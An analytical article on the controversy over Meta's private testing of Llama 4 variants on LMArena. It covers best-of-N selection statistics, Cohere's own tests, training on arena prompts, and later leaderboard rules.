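In the months before the Llama 4 launch, Meta ran unreleased models on LMArena under code names such as "kronus", "polus" and "spider". Singh and colleagues counted 27. They argued that a company can raise its score just by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, which is called best-of-N selection. LMArena replied that the effect is tiny. The two sides largely agree on how much luck can raise a score, and disagree mostly about whether picking a better version counts as cheating.

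### How the critics counted

LMArena doesn't list its private tests, and it seems to remove their battles from the data it publishes. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked both models "Who are you?", then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script's votes shouldn't have affected the rankings.

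By this method, Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43.

A chatbot's account of itself isn't very reliable evidence. Kronus named Meta or Llama 73 times, but the researchers attributed two of the "unicorn-engine" models to Meta based on one answer each. Other companies also build on Llama, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The count of 27 may therefore include a few models that weren't Meta's, and it may omit some that were, because 14 other models never named a maker. LMArena didn't dispute the count in its published reply. In a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, it confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release.

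Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows these models' scores or which of them became experimental Maverick. Some were probably versions of Scout or other models, so Meta may have chosen experimental Maverick from far fewer than 27 candidates, which would reduce all the gains calculated below.

Cohere, which led the study, also had a stake in the matter, since it competes with Meta and has its own models on LMArena. In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers wrote that the study grew out of a question about one of Cohere's models, which seemed to appear in too few battles. When they asked LMArena why, they learned about the private testing. Cohere's stake is a good reason to check the researchers' interpretation, but less of a reason to doubt the count, which LMArena could easily have corrected.

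### What luck can add

Every measured score combines a model's true skill with some noise:

measured score = true skill + noise

True skill here means the score the model would get with unlimited votes. The noise comes from having only a few thousand votes, cast by particular people asking particular questions.

Suppose a company secretly submits 27 copies of one model and publishes the highest score. The copies' scores will differ a little by chance. If this noise follows a bell curve, the published score will on average be about two standard deviations above the model's true score. That is 10 points if the standard deviation is 5, and 20 points if it is 10. Each extra copy adds less than the one before. The average gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 copies and 2.2 for 50.

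The noise shrinks as the number of votes grows. For battles between equally strong models, Singh and colleagues give its standard deviation as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Votes for each copy | Standard deviation of the noise | Average gain from the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 7.8 points | 16 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
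| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

At the time, LMArena announced a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The published score therefore included the votes that had helped the company choose that model. On these figures, luck could have added about 16 points to the score of a model that Meta chose from 27.

LMArena's own simulation found that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 for the same case. Singh and colleagues got 17.7, about seven points more than LMArena, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain for as few as 50 tests.

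These calculations assume that the noise in each version's score is independent. That is a reasonable assumption for LMArena, where each model gets its own battles. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analysed 135,632 public battles and found almost no correlation between the noise in the scores of models from the same company. On many other benchmarks, similar models answer the same fixed list of questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and a company gains less by testing many versions and picking the highest score. The paper calculated that 27 similar variants can be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. LMArena is close to the worst case, in which every extra test gives a company another independent chance of a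 lucky score.

A lucky gain also shrinks as new votes arrive, because they come after the company has made its choice and so aren't biased towards the chosen version. If LMArena combines 2,000 votes from testing with 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 16 points falls to about 8. After 14,000 new votes, it falls to 2.

Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the two Mavericks. If public Maverick was 100 points below experimental Maverick's 1417, the noise in the scores would need a standard deviation of 50 points. Noise that large would mean each variant had only about 50 votes, but LMArena released more than 2,000 battles after the launch. Luck could explain even a 50-point gap only if the scores were based on fewer than 200 votes.

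A lucky 16 points could have lifted experimental Maverick from third place to second, since the next model down was only 10 points behind it in mid-April. That much luck could hardly have caused a fall of thirty places, unless nearly all the models in between had almost the same score.

### When the variants really differ

Companies usually test versions with different training, rather than 27 copies of one model, and some versions really are better at winning votes. The part of the winner's lead that comes from this real difference will remain when new votes are collected.

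Singh and colleagues simulated private testing with a family of variants whose true scores averaged 1200. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These results can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since LMArena objected to a claim of that size.

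LMArena's main objection, made in a technical note titled *Feedback on Figure 7*, was that the gain depends entirely on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and that the researchers had picked that spread arbitrarily. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, they need about 65.

LMArena also complained that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve without modelling any votes. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate individual battles and calculate the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. In an appendix, the closest the paper comes to a reply, they analyse identical and different variants separately. They accept that the gain from identical variants disappears as votes accumulate, but show that the gain from different variants does not. This is correct, but they had to assume how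 much the variants differ, so LMArena's objection to the size of the gain still applies.

Suppose a company tests 27 variants with 2,000 votes each, and the variants' true skills have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best measured score will be about 43 points above their average true skill. About 37 of those points come from real differences in skill and 6 from luck, so the winner's score would fall only slightly with fresh votes.

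Singh and colleagues call all 43 points bias. LMArena would object to only 6 of them, because it thinks helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

If the company releases the winning variant, LMArena has the better argument. The score then describes a model that people can use, and it doesn't matter to them how many others the company discarded. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to a rival that tested only one version, since it may have had equally good models to choose from. Willison also objected that withholding the losing scores hides useful information. A company whose variants all score well has probably built a strong model, while one good score among 21 poor ones suggests that the company was tuning the model to the voters'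 preferences.

But LMArena's defence of private testing doesn't cover this case, because Meta didn't release the variant that scored best. Any real advantage that the experimental Maverick had over the other variants never reached the people who downloaded Llama 4.

Meta also may not have relied mainly on selection. Picking the best of 27 variants would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 50 points. Training a model to please voters can raise every variant's score at once. Zuckerberg described tuning a version for the leaderboard, and a team that did this well might have reached a high score on its first attempt.

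### Cohere's own test

The researchers tried private testing themselves in March 2025. First they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the researchers had left them out. The revised paper gives them as roughly 21 points either way for each score. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four, so LMArena is right that nothing unusual happened.

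However, the critics' argument doesn't require anything unusual to have happened. Ordinary noise gave one copy a higher score, and a company could have kept that score and withdrawn the other. With this much noise, choosing the better of two copies would raise the score by about 6 points on average. This is less than the 17-point gap because the gap includes the lower-scoring copy's bad luck as well as the higher-scoring copy's good luck.

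The researchers then tested two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal tests, and each slightly outperformed the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so LMArena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

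This is the only real evidence in the dispute about how much variants differ. With the noise removed, a 38-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points in true skill, so the best of 27 such variants would be nearly 50 points above average. One pair of models is a very weak basis for an estimate, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends", which may mean they picked a striking comparison. Still, the spread they assumed in their simulation doesn't look absurd.

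### Training on what voters ask

Private testing also gives a company data. Under the 2024 policy, LMSYS would give the developer up to 20% of the votes from a test. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see every prompt people send it. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Old questions help a company prepare for new ones because people ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

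To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from LMArena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
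|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the model's general knowledge stayed about the same or got slightly worse. If human voters had rated the answers as GPT-4o did, the improvement would have raised the model's Arena score by about 200 points, far more than luck could.

LMArena objected that no humans had voted. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, GPT-4o, so a gain there isn't a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues have partly conceded this. Their original abstract reported gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", while the NeurIPS version attributes the figure to ArenaHard. They defend the test by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models. It doesn't show that a model trained on LMArena data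 would improve as much with human voters as it does with GPT-4o, which may itself favor the style of answer that models learn from the data.

The experiment makes it plausible that a company could gain a lot on LMArena without making its model more knowledgeable. But the study does not show that Meta trained experimental Maverick on data from its private tests. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented both the private testing and the risk of fitting models to LMArena as main findings.

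### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues also accused LMArena of letting only a few favoured companies test many variants. They found no private models from academic labs in the three months they studied. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it showed leading models more often to give users a better experience. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* quotes LMArena's argument that the arrangement isn't unfair to one company just because another chooses to run more tests. LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI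 or OpenAI.

The nine tests show that LMArena agreed when a smaller company asked. But Cohere ran at least some of them for this study, and the researchers say it had never tested privately before, so the number is weak evidence of how well ordinary developers understood their options. The 2024 policy explained how LMArena would test an unreleased model, and after the criticism LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that companies could test several. A developer could easily have read the old policy as allowing only one. Companies that knew how LMArena applied the rule had an advantage, even if the rule was the same for everyone.

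### Later rules and new incentives

LMArena first proposed labeling a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and keeping the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. For the best of 27 variants with 2,000 votes each, the average gain from luck would have fallen from 16 points to about 8 by the time the label came off, assuming that LMArena kept counting the earlier votes.

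Under rules published in April 2026, Arena labels a model "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the rules don't specify how many. Every developer can test multiple variants, limited only by the site's capacity. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

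Singh and colleagues had asked for much more. They wanted LMArena to cap the number of variants, permanently publish every variant's score and disclose how many each company had tested. Willison also asked for the number of variants and their scores. Without the number, readers can't work out how much of a new model's score might be luck. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for this number, along with a record showing that they had settled on their candidates before seeing any results. Otherwise, a company could keep adjusting its models in response to the votes.

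A strict cap on private tests would now also affect Arena's business. After the Maverick controversy, Arena introduced AI Evaluations, a commercial product for businesses, developers and AI labs, and it later raised $150 million from investors. Some of its potential customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. Arena has a reason to please these companies, which have good reason to want many private tests.

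This doesn't mean that customers can buy a better rank, and there is no public evidence that any has done so. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to protect the leaderboard, because its evaluations would be worth little if people stopped trusting it. It has published the software that turns votes into scores, so outsiders can check that step, but they can't check how many variants a company tried first.
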